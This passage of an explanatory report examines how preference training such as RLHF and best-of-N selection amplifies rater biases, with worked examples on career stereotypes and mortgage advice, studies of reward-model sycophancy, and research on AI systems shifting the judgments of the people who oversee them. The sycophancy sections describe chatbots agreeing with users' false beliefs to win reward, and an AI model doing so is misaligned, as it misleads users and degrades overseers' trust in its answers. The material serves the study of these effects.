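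Suppose a parent asks which careers might suit a daughter who likes physics. The base policy gives a stereotyped answer 20 percent of the time, recommending teaching and leaving out engineering. When raters compare a stereotyped answer with an otherwise equally good one, they choose the stereotyped one 60 percent of the time. To match those choices, the reward model has to score it higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of a stereotyped answer by $1.5^\beta$. The odds start at 20 to 80, so the share of stereotyped answers rises to 27 percent at a $\beta$ of 1, 66 percent at 5 and 94 percent at 10.

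A $\beta$ of 10 is at the low end of the usual range. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set the penalty for leaving the base policy between 0.01 and 0.1. Shapira's $\beta$ is 1 divided by that penalty, so it usually falls between 10 and 100. But real training can stop well short of the ideal balance between reward and penalty.

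The chatbot's share of stereotyped answers grew from 20 to 94 percent. The raters' 60 percent is how often they pick the stereotyped answer when they see one of each kind, so it would be wrong to say that bias grew from 60 to 94 percent. If the raters had written the answers themselves, perhaps 5 percent would have been stereotyped, or perhaps 50.

The general result is a covariance theorem. Let $g$ be any measure of a trait, such as 1 for a stereotyped answer and 0 for any other. Then

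$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The trait becomes more common exactly when, among the base policy's own answers, it tends to go with larger values of $e^{\beta r}$. If the answer either has the trait or doesn't, the change becomes

$$p_\beta - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the trait's original share, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ for answers with and without it. In the careers example at a $\beta$ of 1, $m_1$ is 1.5, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 1.1. The rise is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 7 percentage points.

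The theorem doesn't depend on why the trait and the reward are correlated. If the base policy's stereotyped answers happen to sound more confident, and raters like confidence, training will make the stereotype more common even if no rater is prejudiced. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour text to which the base model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. That preference could amplify a stereotype that is also a cliché.

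Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the base policy writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that the trait's average then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the proportion of the base policy's answers that score no higher than this one. $U^{N-1}$ is therefore the chance that none of the other $N-1$ answers beats it.

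If only the stereotype earned reward, the system would return a stereotyped answer whenever at least one of the $N$ answers was stereotyped. The chance of that is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59 percent, with four answers and about 97 percent with 16. Raters who preferred the stereotype only 51 to 49 would produce the same result as raters who strongly preferred it, because best-of-N uses only the ranking.

Other qualities also affect the score, which makes a large difference when the highest-scoring of several answers is chosen. Suppose these qualities add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of one point, independent of the stereotype. The best of four answers is then stereotyped about 27 percent of the time, and the best of 16 about 33 percent. In the formula for training, this independent variation cancels out, so the share of stereotyped answers still reaches 94 percent at a $\beta$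 of 10.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The 0.41-point gap in the careers example follows from the assumption that raters lean 60 to 40 in every comparison. Real preferences vary from pair to pair. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the average gap in reward equals the average log-odds of those choices:

$$\text{reward gap} = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P(\text{answer with the trait wins})}{P(\text{answer without it wins})}$$

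The average covers only pairs in which one answer has the trait and the other doesn't. If the reward model can't fit the raters' choices exactly, their lean still produces a gap in the same direction, provided the lean is large enough compared with the model's fitting errors.

Log-odds give great weight to one-sided choices, so answers with a trait can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than answers without it. Suppose 90 percent of the stereotyped career answers are subtle, and raters choose them 60 percent of the time. The other 10 percent state outright that girls can't do engineering, and raters choose those 1 percent of the time. Stereotyped answers then win 54 percent of comparisons, but their average score is about 0.09 points below that of the other answers.

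Very weak training would make stereotyped answers slightly rarer. Stronger training makes them more common, because it nearly eliminates the crude ones but multiplies the subtle ones. The stereotyped share rises from 20 percent before training to 25 percent at a $\beta$ of 1 and 93 percent at 10, and almost all of those answers are subtle. Someone who tested the chatbot only for openly sexist statements would conclude that training had worked.

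A disparity between users adds a complication because it depends on the answers to two different prompts. The table uses the mortgage example, where one rater in five is prejudiced, and assumes that the base policy gives every user the fighting answer half the time. It shows how often the trained chatbot gives that answer, compared with a chatbot trained only on a prejudiced AI rater's choices.

| $\beta$ | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name, human raters | Disparity | Black-sounding name, AI rater | Disparity |
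|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 93 | 77 | 16 | 2 | 91 |
| 10 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

With the human raters, moderate training gives the chatbot a disparity of 16 points. This is amplification, because the raters' own disparity was 10 points and the base policy had none. Strong training nearly removes the disparity, because the raters as a whole prefer the fighting answer for both groups and the chatbot ends up giving it to almost everyone. With the AI rater, the preferred answer depends on the name, so the disparity keeps growing. Whether stronger training makes a chatbot less fair can therefore depend on whether the prejudice is strong enough to reverse the raters' overall preference.

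### The experiments on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others they challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. The researchers scored all the responses with three publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

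The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have changed more than agreement. Responses that support the user may also sound warmer or hedge less, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that style.

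The next test used best-of-N selection on answers from a different language model. Selecting from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher. This supports the theory's main prediction, that the direction of the reward gap determines whether sycophancy rises or falls.

The same language model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it. The measured gaps don't fully explain this, because the three reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Perhaps the gaps were larger where agreement scored higher, or perhaps that model's training differed in some other way.

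The study doesn't trace the reward gaps to particular raters, but there is other evidence that people like agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win comparisons, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater might find agreement more supportive, or might share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, chatbots should become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. This would be easy to test by giving the same pairs of answers to the original users and to strangers.

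### When a bias doesn't grow

Training can only increase a trait that the base policy sometimes shows. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes this point with a similar formula, in which an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero however raters judge it. Shapira and colleagues add that a bias can grow only a little when the base policy almost never, or almost always, gives the biased answer.

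A small starting probability protects less well than a probability of zero, though. If the base policy gave the stereotyped career answer once in 1,000 times, the share would still be under 1 percent at a $\beta$ of 5, but it would reach 5 percent at 10 and 77 percent at 20, a value well within the usual range. Because starting with few stereotyped answers only delays their growth, a developer who finds few before preference training should check again afterwards.

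A trait also won't grow if answers containing it get low reward, either because raters dislike the trait or because those answers are worse in other ways. In the careers example, if raters preferred the unstereotyped answer 60 to 40, a $\beta$ of 5 would reduce the stereotyped share from 20 to about 3 percent. Weak optimization limits the change in both directions. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the original preference for stereotyped answers would raise the stereotyped share by less than one percentage point.

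### Why more raters may not help

If enough people rate the answers, their prejudices will cancel out as long as each rater leans in a different direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that averaging reduces independent errors around a stable preference but leaves a shift that affects everyone in the same direction. They are concerned that the stress of reading distressing material for months under the same working conditions might lead raters to all reward unusually emotional answers. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data on it yet, but the statistical argument applies equally to a prejudice that raters share.

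If raters prefer one kind of answer 60 to 40, a sample of 100 comparisons will typically show a preference of 55 to 65 percent, while a sample of 10,000 will typically show 59.5 to 60.5 percent. The larger sample measures the prejudice more accurately, so the reward model learns it more reliably.

Training can also nearly eliminate answers that only a minority of raters prefer. Slocum and colleagues show that if 80 percent of people prefer one answer and 20 percent prefer another, a chatbot trained with a KL penalty of 0.1 will give the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time, assuming that the base policy gave both equally often. A penalty of 0.1 raises the 4-to-1 ratio to the tenth power, which is about a million to one.

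Pooling raters' choices can overrule people who object strongly to a stereotype. Suppose nine raters in ten choose the stereotyped career answer 60 percent of the time, while the tenth chooses it 10 percent of the time. Overall, the raters choose it in 55 percent of comparisons. At a $\beta$ of 10, the share of stereotyped answers rises from 20 to 65 percent. Pooling can also overrule a prejudiced minority, as the mortgage example showed at the same $\beta$. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority helps when the disagreement is only noise.

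A method called Soft Preference Learning separates two effects of the usual penalty: keeping the chatbot close to the base policy and keeping its answers varied. Developers can then adjust each effect separately to bring the mix of answers closer to the mix of preferences. In the paper that proposed it, the method made answers more varied with less loss of quality than the usual approach of adding randomness, although pushing variety too far still lowered quality.

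Representing raters more faithfully also means representing their prejudices. In the careers example, the setting that Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation would produce stereotyped answers about 57 percent of the time, which is much lower than 94 percent but still nearly three times the base policy's share.

### Does social prejudice grow in this way?

The closest test in a language model used simulated raters. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed each answer in a set of comparisons with a first name that signals a gender and a race. On average, the 60 simulated raters favoured women's names and Black-sounding names by about one point, enough to turn an even choice into a 73 to 27 split.

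They trained two language models on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model but aims for the same ideal policy as RLHF. Before this training, both models signed with each kind of name about half the time. Afterwards, they used women's names 96 to 97 percent of the time and Black-sounding names about 99 percent of the time. The shift on race occurred even though a third of the simulated raters had leaned the other way.

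This confirms that preference training can turn a moderate lean about names into a near-certainty. With a lean of one point, Shapira's formula goes from 50 to 96 percent at a $\beta$ of only about 3.3, so actual training may stop short of the extremes the formula gives at the usual settings. But Ferrara and colleagues planted the bias themselves, and they caution that the experiment tracks a marker in the text and doesn't measure human prejudice. They know of no public dataset that identifies its raters and contains answers with markers of race or gender.

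The strength of raters' preference alone doesn't predict how much training will change a chatbot. In a dataset of about 31,000 judgments by real raters, they favoured longer answers and answers with visible formatting by almost the same amount. Training with DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, but raised the share with formatting by less than the margin of error.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined gender and ethnicity in two datasets of people's choices between images, in reward models trained on such choices, and in an AI video generator before and after tuning with those reward models. In one dataset, people preferred images of men for 18 of 26 activities, and the reward model trained on it, HPSv2.0, strongly favoured men. In the other, people preferred images of women for 11 of 18 activities, and the reward model trained on it,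 PickScore, slightly favoured women. A third reward model, HPSv2.1, also slightly favoured women, but its training data are not public.

The researchers asked the video generator for a person of a given ethnicity doing an everyday activity, without specifying gender. The percentages of men are calculated from the researchers' average scores.

| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference | Men in the videos |
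|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Strongly men | 96% |
| PickScore | Slightly women | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Slightly women | 61% |

Preference tuning increased the male skew in one case and greatly reduced it in the other two, each time shifting the videos toward the gender the reward model favoured. The slight preferences for women had larger effects than the strong preference for men, partly because a generator that already shows 90 percent men has little room to show more. The study didn't measure the raters' bias on the same scale as the videos' bias, so it can't show whether the tuned videos were more biased than the raters.

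Cai and colleagues also changed the labels directly. They trained one reward model on comparisons in which the man always won and another on comparisons in which the woman always won. Tuning with the first produced 98 percent men, and tuning with the second produced 65 percent. This is good evidence that preference labels can change social bias, but no group of real raters would be so one-sided.

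The ethnic mix of people in the videos changed less. When the prompt gave no ethnicity, about 89 percent of them were White before tuning and between 87 and 93 percent afterwards. These percentages assume that the paper's ethnicity scores measure differences from an equal share among the groups that actually appeared. The paper says the equal share is among seven groups, but the scores don't add up that way.

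In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found large changes in the race of the people shown when they optimized images directly. An image generator starts from random noise, and they repeatedly adjusted that noise to raise a reward model's score, without changing the generator. They started with images of Black people and used prompts that didn't mention race. With two of the reward models, a classifier labelled more than 80 percent of the optimized images as showing White people. Optimizing for the reward model PickScore increased the proportion of sexualized images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

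The researchers searched for high-scoring images without altering the generator, so these changes resemble the effect of best-of-N selection more than that of training. The bias may not come from raters either. Several reward models start from CLIP, a model that matches images to text and was not trained on raters' preferences. Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested CLIP, and it generally ranked images of Black people last.

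There is better evidence that raters are the source of bias for one trait, facial attractiveness. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several reward models trained on human preferences give higher scores to attractive faces, while CLIP, the model many of them start from, does not. The effect was weaker in a reward model whose rating instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. That suggests developers may be able to reduce such a bias by changing what they ask raters to judge.

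Preference training doesn't always strengthen prejudice. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured two language models' associations with African American English before and after several kinds of preference training. They gave the models tweets in African American English and standard English and compared the probability each model assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. These covert associations barely changed, even with longer training or different preference data. Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more easily.

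This is consistent with the covariance theorem. The raters had compared chatbot answers for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they probably saw few answers that described someone based on their dialect. If those descriptions weren't linked to reward, training shouldn't make them more or less common. Barnhart and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments with names and videos, where the trait was visible in the outputs being compared, but it is evidence against any general claim that RLHF makes models more prejudiced.

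### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing on a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are now the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ for agreeing and correcting answers. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, training with this penalty gives the one closest to ordinary RLHF. In the careers example, the equivalent penalty would be 0.41 points for a stereotyped answer. It would cancel the raters' preference exactly and keep the stereotyped share at 20 percent.

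The correction keeps training from increasing the bias but doesn't remove the bias already in the base policy. It also requires a program that reliably detects the trait. If the program misses some biased answers, training will push the chatbot towards them. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty, which would be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. They didn't test how the correction affects a chatbot's usefulness, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

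Prejudice would be harder to correct this way. A program can check a factual answer against the truth, but recommending teaching to a girl who likes physics may, on its own, be good advice. The detector would have to compare answers across users or estimate how often each group receives each kind of advice.

Another approach changes the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studies sycophancy and four other biases in reward models, adds comparisons in which the biased answer is labelled as worse. This also requires developers to know which bias to look for.

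Ferrara and colleagues instead estimate how far each rater favours a specified trait, and treat that part of the rater's choices as bias during training. In their experiment with names, this removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift that DPO had caused, with no loss in the quality scores. With real raters, it removed about half of the increase in answer length. When the researchers specified only one of the two biases in the names experiment, the other stayed in the model.

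The method can detect from the choices that one rater favours a trait more than another. But if all raters favour it, the choices look the same whether the raters share a prejudice or the trait makes answers better. The developers have to decide how common the trait should be, and by default the method keeps the base policy's rate. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgments from unbiased raters could settle the question, but developers would first need a way to find such raters.

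## Can a biased system make its overseers more biased in turn?

Unbiased raters are useful to developers only while they stay unbiased. Raters, lenders and doctors who work with an AI system may see thousands of its answers, which could change how they judge cases on their own. If developers train the next version on those changed judgments, a bias can pass from people to the system, back to people, and into the new version. Preference training can amplify a bias in a single round, and this loop could amplify it further with each version.

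### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias through most of this loop. First, 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces, each set shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Most of this bias came from the first block of trials, when the figure was 57 percent, and it shrank with practice.

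The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 judgments. It labeled 65 percent of 300 new sets of faces "more sad", so the lean had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. The same network had almost no lean when the researchers trained it on correct answers, so its design wasn't at fault.

Glickman and Sharot attribute the increase in bias to noise in people's judgments. Only 63 percent of those judgments were correct, and a network that can't predict these labels from the faces can still improve its score by favouring the more common answer. When the researchers used correct labels with a 3-point bias added, the network's bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels, 53 percent of them "more sad", the network answered "more sad" every time. Plecko and Bareinboim's imaginary company hired every man for much the same reason.

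Next, 50 new people judged faces on their own and showed no overall lean (49.9 percent "more sad"). They then judged 300 more sets, each time giving their own answer, seeing the network's, and having the chance to change theirs. Even their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, shifted from 51 percent "more sad" in the first block to 61 percent in the last.

Other groups of 50 saw answers from human partners, or saw answers with a false label.

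| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched when the partner disagreed | "More sad", first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No significant change (average 51.5%) |

The label strongly affected whether people immediately switched their answers. Both the label and the answers they saw affected how far their own judgment drifted. But the human partners answered "more sad" only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the network, so people who worked with them had a smaller bias to learn. The experiment doesn't show that people would resist a human colleague who was as biased as the network.

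Glickman and Sharot say that the AI amplified human bias, and it did rise from 53 percent in the first group to 61 percent in the last. At the final step, though, people who had no bias of their own adopted most of the network's bias without exceeding it, so that step was adoption rather than amplification. It is still worrying, because these people became less accurate even in the judgments they made before seeing the network's answer.

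In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling right. They worked with three scripted algorithms, one of which overestimated by about 25 points. People's estimates were 0.6 points too high at the start and rose to 2.7 points too high with this algorithm. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for longer, and their bias reached about 5 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate by a similar amount, relative to where they started. Participants noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's, so asking overseers whether a tool has affected them may not reveal much.

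Only the third experiment concerned social groups. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the results showed White men. The 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black). Before seeing the generated images, participants chose the White man 32 percent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance, and afterwards they chose him 38 percent of the time. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28 to 27 percent.

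The difference between the groups is about 7 points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13. Participants answered straight after seeing the images, and they were guessing who holds a job rather than deciding who should get one. Someone who took the images as evidence about the profession might guess differently without treating any applicant worse. Glickman and Sharot replicated the result in a follow-up, but they don't know how long the effect lasts.

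### After the AI is switched off

People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after it stops helping them. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended only on whether the tissue had more dark cells or more light ones. A scripted "AI" gave the right answer for most pictures, but was always wrong when 40 percent of the cells were dark and 60 percent were light.

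In the first experiment, with 169 students, those working alone misjudged an average of 0.7 of these pictures out of ten, while those who saw the AI's advice misjudged 2.2. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, tested what happened without the advice.

| Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
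| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had worked with the AI later made several times as many of its characteristic errors as people who hadn't. They also tended to apply its mistaken rule to new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. People who had first done the task well on their own were still influenced by the AI. In the third experiment, people followed its bad advice even though 81 percent of all participants said they had noticed errors in it.

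The second phase followed directly after the first, so Vicente and Matute go too far in describing this as a long-term influence. They also can't say whether participants had learned the AI's rule or had stopped looking closely at the pictures. Inattention would be less alarming for prejudice, since people would recover once they paid attention again. But carelessness alone wouldn't push participants' answers on the ambiguous pictures towards the AI's, so they probably learned something from the AI.

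*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) repeated the test with 243 people. After the AI was removed, those who had used it without a warning made errors on 24 percent of the critical pictures, compared with 6 percent for people who had never used it. People warned that AI can be biased made errors on 15 percent, which didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups. While people were using the AI, the warning made almost no difference (32 percent errors with the warning, 35 percent without). This is a solid replication, but it comes from the same laboratory and uses the same artificial task. Participants also weren't told the race or sex of any patient.

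### Checking an AI that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether overseers who have time to investigate escape the AI's influence. The study was part of research on "scalable oversight", which looks for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do.

Researchers hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban over several weeks. Every question had two possible answers. The freelancers first gave their own probabilities, then read an answer and argument from GPT-4. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75 percent of the questions. The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using other AI tools.

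After this research, the freelancers were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to look into, written by GPT-4, but it didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it. The freelancers would have done about as well by always accepting GPT-4's answer.

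The research helped somewhat, because people moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers less than towards its right ones. Confirmation bias may explain their growing confidence, but so might misleading web pages. If a question is hard because the easily found pages are misleading, someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer might also research their way to the wrong one. Testing this would require comparing how confidence changed with and without AI on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Ten people answered the questions without AI, and they were right 73 percent of the time, but the group is too small to settle this.

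In an earlier experiment from the same paper, 192 people could question GPT-3.5, an older model, for several minutes. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the 75 percent the model achieved alone. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall.

This matters for raters because developers increasingly give them AI assistance, such as a proposed verdict on which of two answers is better. Suppose five raters work alone, each mislabels 30 percent of comparisons, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be wrong only 16 percent of the time. If an AI assistant reduces each rater's error rate to 25 percent but leads all five to make the same mistakes, the majority vote will be wrong 25 percent of the time, so the training data will be worse even though each rater is more accurate.

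Prejudice would be harder than a factual error for raters who use an AI assistant to catch. If the assistant rates the advice "save up and try again" more highly whenever a refused mortgage applicant has a Black-sounding name, a rater who looks for reasons to agree will find some, and a web search won't prove the verdict wrong. This is an extrapolation, because Recchia and colleagues tested only questions with correct answers.

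Raters' confidence won't reliably identify the bad labels either. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that input from language models made people more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. An assistant that has learned to agree with its users could also strengthen a rater's existing prejudice. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises findings by Cheng and colleagues (2026) that people trusted sycophantic chatbots more, preferred them and became more dependent on them.

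### Overrides as training data

A feedback loop forms when a company retrains its system on the decisions people made with its help. Suppose a bank's AI recommends approving a minority applicant and a loan officer refuses. Because the applicant never gets the loan, there is no repayment record to show whether the refusal was a mistake, and the bank logs it as the correct answer. The override looks especially valuable to a developer because it seems to show where the AI went wrong. The next version then learns to recommend refusing similar applicants.

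*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses this process for the quality of decisions in general. If people improve on the AI's recommendations, each new version learns from better examples and quality rises, but if they make the recommendations worse, quality falls. Either way, the process can reach a stable point, where people's decisions are no better or worse than the AI's recommendations and retraining changes nothing. Decisions at that point may be far from the best possible. A company that judges its AI by how closely it matches staff decisions can't tell a good stable point from a bad one.

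The same reasoning applies to disparity. Take a lender whose decisions alone have a disparity of 6 percentage points, and an AI that starts with none. Assume that applicants in both groups are equally creditworthy, that the lender's decisions with the AI always fall halfway between the two disparities, and that each new version learns only from the latest decisions. Then

$$J_t = \frac{H_t + A_t}{2}, \qquad A_{t+1} = kJ_t, \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + c\,(A_t - H_t)$$

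In round $t$, $H$ is the lender's own disparity, $A$ is the AI's and $J$ is the joint one. $k$ measures how strongly retraining reproduces the disparity in the log. It is 1 if the new version copies that disparity exactly, 1.5 if it exaggerates it by half, and 0 if the bank trains only on independently checked answers. (Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated people's bias about fivefold.) The lender's own judgment moves a fraction $c$ of the way towards the AI's in each round, and the table uses values of 0 and 0.25 for $c$.

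| Training data | Lender's own judgment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, copied exactly | Fixed | 3 | 4.5 | 5.3 | Settles at 6 |
| Log, copied exactly | Drifts | 3 | 3.8 | 3.9 | Settles at 4 |
| Log, exaggerated by half | Fixed | 3 | 5.3 | 6.9 | Settles at 12 |
| Log, exaggerated by half | Drifts | 3 | 4.5 | 5.6 | Keeps growing |
| Checked answers | Fixed | 3 | 3 | 3 | Stays at 3 |
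| Checked answers | Drifts | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | Shrinks to 0 |

In the first row, the AI gradually learns the lender's prejudice until it makes the same decisions the lender would have made alone. In round 1 the lender has to refuse at least 30 out of every 1,000 minority applicants whom the AI would approve. The number falls to 15 in round 2 and about 8 in round 3. These overrides become rarer because the AI has started making the prejudiced refusals itself, but the bank might mistake the decline for progress.

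A lender who learns from the AI can end up reducing the disparity or increasing it. When retraining copies the log exactly, drift lowers the final disparity from 6 to 4, because the lender picks up some of the AI's original fairness. But when retraining exaggerates the disparity in the log, drift removes the limit on its growth. The AI's disparity rises above the lender's, the lender's rises in response, and by round 6 the lender's own disparity is about 7, higher than at the start. Under these assumptions, with any drift by the lender, the disparity grows when $k$ is above 1 and shrinks toward zero when $k$ is below 1.

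In the opposite case, the lender starts fair and the AI starts with a disparity of 6. If the lender's judgment never changes and retraining copies the log, the joint disparity falls from 3 to 1.5 to 0.8 and on toward zero, as the designers of human oversight would hope. If the lender instead drifts a quarter of the way toward the AI each round, both end up at 2, so the AI has made its overseer prejudiced, although the overseer has also made the AI much fairer.

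Real banks might not match these assumptions. They might keep older records in the training data, which would slow the changes. A model without race among its inputs might reproduce only part of the disparity, which would lower $k$. Lenders might also reject an AI's recommendations if they became obviously unfair. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Such resistance would eventually limit a runaway loop, but lenders whose own judgments have shifted along with the AI's may take longer to notice the bias.

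Sühr and colleagues tested their own model with 1,408 people, who tried to pack the most valuable items into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. People improved on the AI's suggestions at many levels of AI quality, although they sometimes submitted something worse than the suggestion, and paying them for better answers didn't help. The researchers estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92 percent of the best possible value, but they based this on people's responses to AI systems of different quality and didn't run the retraining itself. The result shows that a loop can improve decisions on average, but the task didn't involve race or gender, so it doesn't show whether a loop would treat groups more equally.

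### Evidence outside the laboratory

One clinic has reported that an AI changed a professional's unaided judgment, apparently for the better. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a nurse practitioner at the Toronto children's hospital who oversaw a model that predicts how serious a kidney blockage is from ultrasound images. The hospital was running the model silently, meaning its predictions weren't supposed to affect treatment, but she began to anticipate them. Over three years, the share of her patients with the condition whom she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80 to 58 percent.

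The research team attributes the fall to her exposure to the model and says that nothing else in her practice had changed. This explanation is hard to confirm with one clinician and no comparison group. But if they are right, a silent trial doesn't keep human judgment independent of the AI. A hospital that later compared the model's predictions with her decisions would find closer agreement, partly because exposure to the model had shaped her judgment. The team recommends limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care.

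*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found no clear evidence of the same kind of influence among forecasters. It examined 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards those of three language models, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also took its "after" forecasts from February 2023 onwards, often before the three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had been released. At that point, only older models with similar biases could have influenced forecasters.

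Spiro also found that the three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Switching suppliers may therefore fail to break a loop, because a second AI may repeat the first one's mistakes instead of exposing them. But models don't necessarily share the same prejudices, since the four tested for sex bias in diagnosis in early 2026 had different biases.

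*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* goes much further, arguing that the loop is already making each generation of language models more biased than the last. It cites studies in which many biases increased in newer models. A loop could cause that, but so could changes in model size, training methods or other data. The trend also isn't universal. Young and Matthews found few racial or sex differences when they tested models on pain treatment in late 2026.

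Companies do train working systems on people's earlier choices. Jobindex's recommender system, for example, learned only from candidates whom recruiters had chosen to contact. If recruiters now contact more men because the system lists more men, the next version will learn from a higher share of men. But the recruiters also corrected part of the system's skew, which should reduce the skew in the next version. Kaya and Bogers didn't compare successive versions, so we can't tell from their figures which effect is stronger.

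## Which changes to the reviewer's task reduce the effect of prejudice?

A company that retrains its AI on reviewers' decisions could try to keep prejudice out of the training data by changing how the reviewers work. It might hide the AI's answer until they have given their own, explain the AI's reasoning, let them consult one another, or limit their power to override it. Many of these ideas began as ways to make reviewers more accurate, but accuracy can rise without narrowing the gap between groups. If doctors correctly diagnose 70 percent of patients with light skin and 60 percent of those with dark skin, training that adds 10 points to both figures helps both groups but leaves the gap at 10 points.

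### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree with an AI more often when they see its advice before forming their own view. An obvious remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer first.

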